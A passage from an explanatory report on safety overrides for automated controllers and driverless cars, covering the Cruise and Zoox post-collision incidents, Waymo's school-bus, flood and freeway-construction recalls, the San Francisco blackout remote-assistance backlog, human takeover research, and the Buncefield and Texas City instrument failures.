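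A backup can also fail without anyone noticing. Suppose a secondary braking system develops a hidden fault once in 10,000 driving hours on average. It will be out of order about 18% of the time if technicians test it every 4,000 hours, and about 0.06% of the time if they test it every 12 hours. Waymo's cars run thousands of checks a second, which should find a dead circuit quickly, but a worn brake part may show up only when the backup brakes.

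### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary. The car braked hard but hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, dragging her about 6 metres at up to roughly 11 km/h. She survived with serious injuries.

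The second movement was a programmed safety response. After any collision, Cruise's software had to select whether the car would stay put or clear the lane. It wrongly classified this collision as a side impact, for which the programmed response was to pull over. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that a side camera had the woman's legs in view. The software detected them briefly but did not keep track of them. A trajectory check that relied on the list of tracked objects would have shown the path to the kerb as clear.

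Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised that the car had hit something and would have investigated before driving on, but this car had nobody on board to get out and look. The failure was in perception and in the logic for choosing a response. Nothing in the public findings attributes it to reinforcement learning, and either fault could occur in a car with an entirely hand-written planner.

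California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company halted driverless operations nationwide two days later. In November it recalled the software in 950 cars and changed the collision response so that a car would remain stationary after a crash like this one. Cruise had left the dragging out of its early crash reports to NHTSA, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the omission. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, before Cruise had resumed driverless rides, so the new response was never properly tested in service.

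Zoox had the same problem as Cruise. In May 2025, also in San Francisco, an e-scooter rider ran into a stopped, empty Zoox robotaxi and fell right beside it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037*, the robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the fallen rider. Zoox paused all its driverless operations and recalled the software.

In both cases the car had already stopped, as a fallback is meant to make it do, and the danger came from moving again. After a collision, the software should need positive evidence that nobody is under or against the car before it moves. An empty list of tracked objects isn't enough when the sensors have a poor view of the ground beside the wheels. A rule never to move after a collision would be simpler and would have prevented the dragging, but it would also stop a car from leaving a railway crossing after a collision there.

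## What happens when control passes to a human?

A person looking at a car that has stopped after a collision can often tell whether it is on a railway crossing or on top of someone, even when the software can't. Designers of both plants and vehicles therefore keep people as a further override. How much they can help depends on what they can see, how long they have, and how many other machines need their attention at the same time.

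### Who takes over, and with how much warning

A plant operator knows the process and has its recent history on the screens. If a reading looks wrong, the operator can send a colleague to check a gauge. The operator usually has minutes to act, and in the heated vessel described earlier had between two and ten minutes before the interlock closed the steam valve. If the operator does nothing, the interlock or the safety instrumented system (SIS) still acts, and the plant loses production.

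In a car with conditional automation (SAE Level 3), the driver is allowed to look away from the road but must take over when the car signals. A driver who looks up sees more than any camera feed could show, but may not have watched the road for the last half hour.

A remote assistant sees the road through the car's cameras. Each Waymo agent takes a request from a shared pool, answers it and moves on to another car, so the agent hasn't seen how the situation developed. Companies differ in what their vehicles do when no answer comes. Aurora (2026) told the US senator Edward Markey that its driverless trucks would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's robotaxis have sometimes waited where they were.

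| | Plant operator | Level 3 driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person sees | Trends, alarms, reports from colleagues on site | The road itself, after looking up | Camera images and the car's question |
| Usual time to act | Minutes | About ten seconds | Seconds, or longer if the car has stopped somewhere safe |
| Responsible for | A section of a plant | One car | Requests from a whole fleet |
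| If nobody answers | An interlock or the SIS acts | The car brakes to a stop | The car pulls over or waits |

### Is ten seconds enough for a driver?

UN Regulation 157 sets the handover rules for Level 3 cars in the many countries that apply it. According to *ALKS*, a page from the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, the first version covered driving in a single lane at up to 60 km/h, and a later version allows lane changes and speeds up to 130 km/h. While the system is on, it must manage every situation, including its own failures. When it needs the driver to take over, it issues a *transition demand*. The car must then suspend whatever else the driver was doing on its built-in displays, according to the text that MarkLines reproduces.

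The car must make its warning more insistent within four seconds. If the driver does not take over, the car must normally keep driving for at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself, though it may begin stopping at once if there is a severe fault. At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², the usual maximum for this manoeuvre, it needs another 163 metres to stop.

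Most drivers take over well within ten seconds. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or tablet and less time if the situation was urgent. But some drivers take much longer than average. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 people took over in a simulator with no emergency, and their times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds.

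These times also measure only when the driver takes hold of the controls. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to Manual*, found that drivers in a simulator needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *Take Over!*, gave some drivers five seconds' warning of an obstacle and others seven. The drivers with less time reacted sooner but generally drove worse.

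Volunteers in such experiments know they are being studied and often expect a takeover, so real drivers may well be slower. Under the regulation, the car stops if the driver never responds. The regulation offers less protection when a driver grabs the wheel after three seconds and steers badly, because the automation has already handed over control.

### Too many alarms

Plant operators have more time to respond than drivers, but they may have to deal with many problems at once. The main industry guides, EEMUA 191 from Britain and ISA-18.2 from the United States, treat an average of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes as acceptable and about two as the most an operator can manage. More than ten alarms in ten minutes is an *alarm flood*. The American standard recommends that floods take up less than about 1% of the time, which allows roughly ten of these ten-minute periods a week.

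An operator who gets two alarms in ten minutes has five minutes to diagnose and correct each problem, but only one minute for each if ten alarms arrive in that time. The risk calculation for the heated vessel assumed that the alarm response fails one time in ten, which can't be justified during a flood of alarms.

Real alarm floods can be far worse. Before an explosion at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery in Wales in July 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in about 11 minutes, or about one every 2.4 seconds, according to HSE's investigation. The control system also showed a valve as open when it was shut, so the operators had to find one false indication among hundreds of alarms.

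A learned controller could make alarm floods more likely if it hides a slowly developing fault by compensating for it, as with the fouled heat exchanger described earlier. No alarm may sound until the steam valve is fully open, and then temperature, pressure and product quality may all go out of range at once.

Another weakness of alarms for unfamiliar inputs is that operators will probably stop checking them if they learn that nearly all are needless. This could happen even though the trigger described earlier would add only about ten alarms a week to the thousand or so that the guides accept.

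### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is mainly about process plants and aircraft. It describes a designer who regards people as unreliable and tries to replace them. The designer automates the tasks that are easy enough to specify and leaves the operator with the rest, which may include the hardest ones. The operator also has to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

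People are poorly suited to both monitoring an automated process and taking over from it. Research on vigilance has shown that even a motivated person can't watch a display for much more than half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice, and an up-to-date picture of the process, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this, and the plant is probably behaving abnormally, so the job requires more skill than usual.

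Lisanne Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the most spending on operator training. Her remedies included letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift or practise on a simulator.

Later studies support much of this but suggest that some skills last better than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying skills were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments. A plant operator's job in an emergency is closer to those tasks than to hand-flying.

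Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). More automation improved routine performance but made people worse at coping when it failed, especially once the automation chose actions instead of only supplying information. These results suggest that the risky step at Yokkaichi was letting the system change valve settings itself instead of only suggesting them.

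The strongest contrary evidence comes from *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020), which didn't find that pattern among licensed nuclear operators in a realistic simulator. Their work setting is much like a chemical plant's control room. Professional crews with good procedures and regular training may avoid the problem, which supports Bainbridge's advice more than it contradicts it.

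Skill can also fade quickly. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined four Polish centres that had started using AI to spot growths in the bowel. Doctors working without the AI found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

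The Yokkaichi operators who phoned to ask whether they could stop the policy could tell it was using the valves oddly because they had operated the valves by hand for years. An operator hired since 2022 may never have done so.

### The San Francisco blackout

Remote assistance raises a different problem, because one event can make hundreds of cars need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sometimes a car also sent a request for a person to confirm that it could go. Waymo had adopted these confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and it said after the outage that they needed to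 change to suit a larger fleet.

According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission, the cars had no notable difficulty in the first hours. At about 5 p.m., the requests began to far exceed their usual number, the answers slowed, and some cars waited at dark intersections for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that outside experts at first suspected a loss of mobile service, but Waymo blames a backlog of requests to its remote staff. The difference matters because a Waymo car that loses its connection is designed to keep driving until it finds somewhere to pull over. In San Francisco, the cars could apparently still reach the remote staff and waited for a reply.

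Waymo's filing reports 829 vehicles in the area affected by the power outage between noon and 11 p.m., and 1,593 *stoppages*, meaning stops of two minutes or more in which a car can't proceed without outside help. That is about 1.9 stoppages per vehicle. SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis had stalled, but this figure must count stoppages rather than vehicles, since Axios puts the company's whole San Francisco fleet at about 1,000. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials used the number correctly at a later hearing.

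Waymo says some of these stops had ordinary causes, such as heavy traffic. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. In the rest, someone had to retrieve the car, and SFCTA's count of at least 63 manual retrievals agrees with that percentage. However, a two-minute stall and a fifty-minute stall count the same in these figures, and Waymo declined to tell the hearing how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

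City records show that some of the stalls hindered emergency crews. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that set out at 5:14 p.m. and met a disabled Waymo car on the way. Staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another car blocked a fire engine on its way to a working fire, and a dispatcher who called the hotline was still on hold ten minutes later. At about 2:20 p.m., firefighters at the burning substation had to move a Waymo car to make room for more engines, which is hard to reconcile with the company's account of a quiet afternoon.

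Dispatchers spent two hours and 36 minutes on 31 calls to the hotline, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The hotline was in effect a second queue, and it failed along with the first. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announced a rule requiring companies to respond to calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. The rule does not cover requests from the cars.

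### How a queue can stop a fleet

A calculation shows how a fleet that copes well on most days can get stuck. The numbers are illustrative, not Waymo's. Suppose 1,000 cars are driving in a district without power. Each moving car sends a request every 10 minutes on average, then waits for the answer. Fifteen agents each take a minute per answer, so together they give 15 answers a minute.

At first the cars send 1,000 ÷ 10 = 100 requests a minute, and the backlog grows by about 85 cars a minute. A waiting car sends no new requests, so the flow of requests falls as more cars stop. After ten minutes, only about 460 cars are still moving. The numbers settle when requests and answers balance:

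moving cars ÷ 10 = 15, so moving cars = 150

The other 850 cars are waiting or being served. Since 15 of them leave the queue every minute, each car spends

850 ÷ 15 = about 57 minutes

there, for an answer that takes one minute. It then drives for ten minutes on average and joins the queue again.

| Arrangement | Cars moving | Cars stopped | Time stopped per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 agents, a request every 10 minutes | 150 | 850 | 57 minutes |
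| 30 agents | 300 | 700 | 23 minutes |
| 100 agents | About 910 | About 90 | About 1 minute |
| 15 agents, a request every hour | 900 | 100 | 7 minutes |
| 15 agents, a request every 100 minutes | About 990 | About 10 | About 1 minute |

Doubling the staff still leaves 700 cars stopped, while cutting requests to a tenth clears the queue with no extra staff. The 15 agents can keep up as long as each car's requests are at least 66 minutes apart. When requests come more often, the delay grows quickly, which may be why the San Francisco fleet got through the early afternoon and then jammed within an hour.

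The example is too harsh in assuming that no car ever resolves its own question, since Waymo told Markey that its cars settle the vast majority of their requests before an agent replies. But it also leaves out stalled cars blocking each other, which makes it milder than reality. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Smith points to pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis that night, so that some had to move before others could. Smith adds that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can lengthen delays beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause.

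The assumed staffing is plausible. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide in February 2026, and Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) puts the fleet at about 3,000 robotaxis. That is about 23 agents per 1,000 cars. More of the agents could switch to one city in an emergency, but they may answer only the kinds of request Waymo has certified them for, and some of the 70 handle collisions and calls from the police.

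Waymo's remedies mostly reduce the number of requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars enough context to cross more dark signals without confirmation, and an alert warns staff when such requests suddenly increase. The table suggests that reducing requests is the right place to start. But the cars lose a check at the intersections where they used to request one, so the change is safe only if the software was already right nearly every time. Waymo says that a car may send a request even when it can confidently proceed, which is some evidence that the software was.

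Other remedies protect against causes that nobody has foreseen. Zoox monitors its remote staff's workload and makes fewer robotaxis available when it is too high. In the example, 15 remote staff could support about 165 cars through the blackout. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, argues that regulators should require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures.

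A car could also stop waiting after a minute or two and pull over. According to Smith, a car arguably belongs at Level 3 if it pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't, because it depends on a person to resolve the situation. A Level 4 car should reach a minimal risk condition by itself, and it is doubtful that stopping in a busy intersection counts as one.

### A wrong answer in Austin

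A human can also answer promptly but wrongly. In the Austin school-bus case of 12 January 2026, described earlier, a stopped Waymo car drove past the bus's extended stop arms because a remote agent mistakenly answered "No".

Human drivers did no better that morning. According to the NTSB, six vehicles passed the bus, and the Waymo car had been the first to stop. Four of the others passed before the agent replied. The agent may have seen this traffic and concluded that the bus wasn't loading, but the preliminary account doesn't describe what was on the agent's screen.

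In *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered old images. Neither seems a likely explanation. The agent worked in Novi, Michigan, not at one of Waymo's overseas centres, and so probably held a US licence. The stop arms were still out when the car drove past, so a picture a fraction of a second old would have shown much the same scene.

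The report's other, stronger objection is that all seven companies questioned said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but the car in Austin didn't. That promise is easier to keep when the car can check the advice itself. If an agent suggests a path through a cyclist, the car can check the path against its own sensor data and reject it. In Austin, the car requested a fact that its software apparently couldn't determine, so it had little basis for rejecting the reply.

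Waymo could still have treated the two possible answers differently, because a wrong "yes" causes a short delay, while a wrong "no" can put a child in danger. It could require a second agent to agree before a car passes a possible school bus. If each agent is wrong one time in 100 and their mistakes are independent, both are wrong one time in 10,000. Their mistakes won't be fully independent when they look at the same unclear image, and using a second agent would worsen a backlog like San Francisco's. The second check still seems worthwhile for school buses, which are a small share of all requests.

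### What companies disclose about remote staff

Markey wrote to seven companies in February 2026: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. None would disclose how often its vehicles need remote help. Waymo also withheld its ratio of staff to vehicles, its operating procedures and any list of incidents in which remote advice played a part, calling them confidential business information. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) describes a hearing on 9 January at which Waymo's representative declined to give the number of stoppages from the blackout. Waymo released the number three weeks later.

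The companies were more open about what remote staff may do. Most allow them only to give information or suggest a path. Tesla lets them drive a car as a last resort, starting at no more than 2 mph and never going above 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, while a team based entirely in the United States handles collisions and other complex events.

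Several companies also reported how long a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the remote centre. Waymo's median is about 150 milliseconds one way for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. May Mobility gave a range of 100 to 140 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500, and Nuro gave 200. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Markey's office treats these delays as a serious risk and cites research that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A person steering remotely needs an immediate picture, but when the car steers itself and a person only advises it, the time until that person answers matters much more. In the blackout, that wait was long enough to leave cars standing at intersections.

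Waymo says only that requests are answered in "a matter of seconds" on average. That average comes mostly from ordinary days, so it is a poor guide to response times during a blackout. To judge whether a fleet has enough staff, a regulator would also need figures for the slowest answers, such as the time within which 99.9% of requests get a reply, and the number of cars that stay in a traffic lane while they wait. Waymo argues that the raw number of requests isn't a useful measure, because its cars resolve most of them alone. That objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to a count of the cars that wait.

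## Which failures have got past the overrides?

A failure can get past an override because the override doesn't detect the dangerous condition, detects it but responds too weakly, or is itself out of order. Waymo's recalls are the best public examples of the first two, because a US company that corrects a safety defect has to describe it to NHTSA, even if the correction is only a software update. The clearest examples of broken safeguards are two accidents from 2005, at a fuel depot and a refinery, neither of which involved a learned controller.

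Waymo's filings describe what its cars did wrong but not how the company trained the software responsible. As with the crash reports discussed earlier, we therefore can't tell from them whether reinforcement learning was at fault.

### Cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street and stopped beside a school bus that was letting children off. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car then drove around the front of the bus, past its extended crossing arm and close to the children, and continued down the road along the far side of the bus, past its stop arm.

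The car had evidently detected the bus, since it stopped. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained how a car could then move off too early. Its software has features that keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A new release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. As a result, the software could wrongly classify a waiting car as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the road.

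Two sensible rules conflicted, and the wrong one took priority. The features for not blocking a bus were older and hadn't caused this behaviour before, so testing them separately from the new predictions might have missed the problem.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, after its cars began passing extended school-bus stop arms more often. The company installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Waymo told NHTSA that the sensors used to detect and avoid people remained fully functional as the cars drove past. But drivers have to stop for a school bus partly because a child may run out from behind it, where the sensors may have no view.

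Incidents continued after the correction. The Austin school district reported five more to NHTSA in November, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. The district wanted Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Waymo refused, saying that the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. NTSB is investigating two incidents from January 2026, one of which followed the remote agent's wrong answer described in the previous section.

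On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished installing the fix. School authorities documented 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. The blog Bot Mutiny, in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), notes that NHTSA is keeping its total confidential.

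The correction may have worked even if most of the incidents came after it. The fault was on the road for about two months before the correction, and the year since has included about nine months of school. If 12 incidents had happened before the correction and 13 after it, for example, the rate would have fallen from six a month to about 1.4. The true figures could be better or much worse, and outsiders can't calculate the rate without the total number of incidents.

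Bot Mutiny quotes Waymo's reply that it has made significant improvements and received no citations since March. Schools were closed for part of that time, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it. The first event that Waymo traced to this fault did not result in a citation.

The query also has to separate violations by cause. Changing the priority of two rules wouldn't have stopped the car that acted on a remote agent's wrong answer, even though the violation would have looked the same from the roadside.

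### Slowing down for floodwater

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and kept going. Waymo filed a recall covering 3,791 vehicles with NHTSA on 6 May.

The software detected the water but only slowed the car, which was too weak a response. At 40 mph, a car braking at 4 m/s² can stop in about 40 metres. Slowing down is a good response to many uncertain hazards, such as a pedestrian near the kerb, because it gives the car more time and makes any impact less severe. But it doesn't change how deep the water is. The software needed a level of uncertainty at which the car would stop.

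The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. Such restrictions help only if someone predicts the flood. In May, flash floods in Atlanta caught several cars, one of which needed recovery, according to FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. Waymo then paused its service there. It's unclear whether the restrictions were meant to cover the roads those cars were on.

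The restrictions were also only an interim remedy. In its reply to the recall filing, NHTSA told Waymo to submit an amended report describing the final one.

### Driving into closed freeway lanes

In Phoenix, six Waymo cars drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and entered planned construction zones, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo stated that the cars had not recognised the signs. It restricted freeway driving until it had made changes, including better awareness of closures.

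On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, but did not specify how many cars each explanation applied to. If a car entered a closed lane to avoid another hazard, the hazard-avoidance function created a danger that another safety function should have prevented.

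Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and later recalled 3,871 vehicles. The new software was better at recognising freeway construction, gave it more appropriate priority over other hazards, and slowed the car if it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered such a zone. The company began to resume freeway trips on 25 June. Parks, in *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, counts this as the fleet's sixth recall. Some of the earlier recalls were over collisions with gates, chains and utility poles.

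According to FOX Business, Waymo says its cars go through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. That figure appears to include city streets, so it is a poor basis for judging whether thirteen entries is a small number for freeways. Five of the entries happened on one day in Phoenix and seven on one day in the Bay Area. Waymo's cars run the same software, so if one makes a mistake at a closure, others will probably make it too until somebody intervenes, whereas one human driver's mistake at a badly marked closure doesn't make the next driver's mistake much more likely.

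The problem returned in the autumn. Waymo reported eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November 2026 and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). None of the eleven caused a collision or injury. Waymo had updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*), so the last three incidents happened three days after the update.

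Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, one for closed lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic. The second followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a car had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. According to Rivers, the fault was a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals, so the car apparently no longer followed the instruction once it couldn't see the officer.

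Cruise's software made a similar mistake when it detected a pedestrian's legs and then lost track of them. If an override responds only to what the sensors currently show, it can release the car as soon as the reason for stopping is hidden. Waymo finished installing its correction for manual traffic control on 6 November, before it filed the recall, but it was still working on a remedy for closed lanes.

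### Why a collision check can approve an empty lane

A closed lane has no ordinary traffic in it, so to a collision check it may be the clearest path on the freeway.

The cones don't necessarily block the path. Suppose they stand 30 metres apart, and a car 2 metres wide is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) while moving sideways at 2 m/s. It moves 1 metre sideways for every 10 metres forward, so its path crosses the line of cones over a length of

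2 × 10 = 20 metres

and fits through the gap with 10 metres to spare. The whole path is free of objects, so a checker that tests only for collisions would approve it.

The danger comes from things the sensors can't see yet, such as a worker behind a lorry or a trench further on. With the response time and braking assumed in earlier examples, the car needs 60 metres to stop. If a worker steps out 30 metres ahead, the checker will reject the path, but too late for the car to stop before reaching them.

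Lane closures and school bus stop arms protect people from dangers that drivers may not see in time. A checker that tests only whether a space is empty will miss these restrictions, so it must also test whether the car is allowed to enter. Waymo's validation layer is supposed to check traffic laws too, so it may contain a rule against entering closed lanes. But that rule doesn't help if the perception software hasn't identified the lane as closed, and in Phoenix the cars missed the signs. A map of planned closures would catch some of these errors, but it wouldn't show a lane that a crew closed ten minutes ago.

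### California's ban and the withdrawal from freeways

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The restriction applies to the company's permits for both commercial deployment and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman told KQED that the operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). The DMV acted mainly because Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones where people were working, even after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents.

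The DMV cited two recent cases. In one, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In the other, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 during a traffic break, in which police vehicles hold back the traffic behind them. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a video in which an officer swerves in front of the car to make it slow down.

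Potter dates these incidents to 5 and 6 November, but KQED reported on 17 November that both had happened the previous week, which fits Waymo's three entries for 9 November. The later date is more likely and would help explain why the DMV acted so soon after Waymo's update.

Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" but stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide, including in places where the DMV has no authority. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five areas where Waymo had allowed freeway driving: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo still operates on ordinary streets and tests on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel.

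The DMV will lift the restriction once Waymo shows that its corrections let its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The department has given no timetable. At the end of November the restriction was still in force, and Waymo had not finished a remedy for closed lanes.

Withdrawing every car from freeways at once is itself an override. Like shutting down a plant, it removes the hazardous situation instead of trying to control it. A car that never enters a freeway doesn't need to recognise a closed lane there. The withdrawal is therefore more dependable than the flood restrictions, which require someone to predict where water will collect.

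The main weakness of this restriction is that people impose it only after something has gone wrong. In May, Waymo acted the day after seven cars had entered active construction lanes. The restriction also moves trips onto city streets, where there are more pedestrians and cyclists, so the overall risk may not fall by much.

The decision to resume operation also matters. The water tank's controller needed a lower threshold for resuming control than for losing it. A fleet taken off freeways also needs stronger evidence for going back than having had no new incidents while it was off them. Waymo returned about five weeks after it withdrew in May. The closed-lane incidents in its November filing began just over three months later.

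### Why the vehicle counts differ

Each recall filing covers only vehicles with the affected equipment or software, and Waymo's fleet has grown quickly. A recall Waymo filed in May 2025 covered only 1,212 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025).

| Action | Vehicles | Which vehicles | Known incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| School-bus recall, December 2025 | 3,067 | Driverless-capable, with software released from 20 August to before 5 November 2025 | 12 citations |
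| Flood recall, May 2026 | 3,791 | Driverless-capable, fifth and sixth generation | One in the filing |
| Construction-zone recall, June 2026 | 3,871 | Fifth generation, capable of driverless freeway driving | 13 entries |
| School-bus query, November 2026 | 2,895 | Vehicles in NHTSA's review of the school-bus remedy | Total confidential |
| Closed-lane recall, November 2026 | 4,488 | Fifth and sixth generation | 11 entries |
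| Manual-traffic recall, November 2026 | 4,488 | Apparently the same vehicles | One collision |

The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that the November recalls covered 3,871 vehicles. The 3,871 figure is from June, and the 4,488 that Rivers gives is more likely to be right. NHTSA estimated 2,000 in October 2025, before Waymo filed its own count.

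The school-bus query covers 2,895 vehicles, fewer than the 3,067 covered by the recall under review. Some of the cars may have left the fleet in the meantime, but neither Waymo nor NHTSA has publicly explained the difference.

### Broken level instruments at Buncefield and Texas City

The remote staff were the safeguard that failed in the Austin school-bus case and the San Francisco blackout. Process plants have had failures in which both an instrument and its backup stopped working.

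The published accounts of Yokkaichi, Fadhili and Google's data centres include no accidents caused by a learned controller. This is weak evidence of safety, because there are few such installations and the accounts omit near misses. Plants also don't have to file anything like Waymo's recalls when they correct a policy.

Accidents that didn't involve reinforcement learning show how the safeguards around any controller can fail. On the night of 10 December 2005, a pipeline was filling a petrol tank at Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London. At about 3 a.m. the level gauge stuck with the tank about two-thirds full, while petrol kept flowing in. The ordinary level alarms used the same gauge, so none of them sounded.

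A separate switch near the top of the tank should have stopped the flow. Britain's official investigation found that the switch needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. Nobody had fitted one, because the supplier had not told the installers or the site's staff what the padlock was for. The tank started to overflow at about 5:40, and the petrol vapour exploded at 6:01, injuring more than 40 people but killing nobody.

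The switch had its own sensor, but this did not help because the switch had a hidden fault. The gauge had also stuck 14 times since the end of August, or about once a week. Whenever the gauge stuck while the tank was filling, the switch was the last automatic protection against an overflow.

The accident at BP's refinery in Texas City on 23 March 2005 combined several kinds of failure. During a start-up, operators pumped liquid into a distillation tower for about three hours while almost none was leaving it. The tower was 170 feet tall, but its level transmitter covered only about the bottom 9 feet. One high-level alarm sounded early on, but the operators kept pumping because they often filled the tower above that level during start-ups. A second, separate alarm should have sounded soon afterwards but didn't.

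Once the liquid had completely covered the transmitter, the reading depended on the liquid's density, so the indicated level slowly fell as the liquid warmed up and became less dense. The CSB found that the transmitter was showing about 8 feet when the true level was 158 feet.

When the tower overfilled, its relief valves opened as designed, but they sent the liquid to a drum whose vent stack was open to the air. The drum overflowed, and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

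A learned controller using the same instruments would have received the same false readings. At Buncefield, a check for readings that stay flat could have exposed the stuck gauge. The same check would have failed at Texas City, where the reading was changing and seemed to be returning to normal. Comparing the flow in with the flow out would have worked at both sites. Liquid was entering each vessel much faster than it was leaving, so the level could not have been constant or falling.

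## What must be shown before a learned controller may take charge, and who decides?

Before a learned controller takes charge, its owner should be able to show that the overrides will work and that the controller won't need them too often. The safety switch at Buncefield would probably have passed a review of the drawings, and only an inspection of the installed switch would have revealed the missing padlock.

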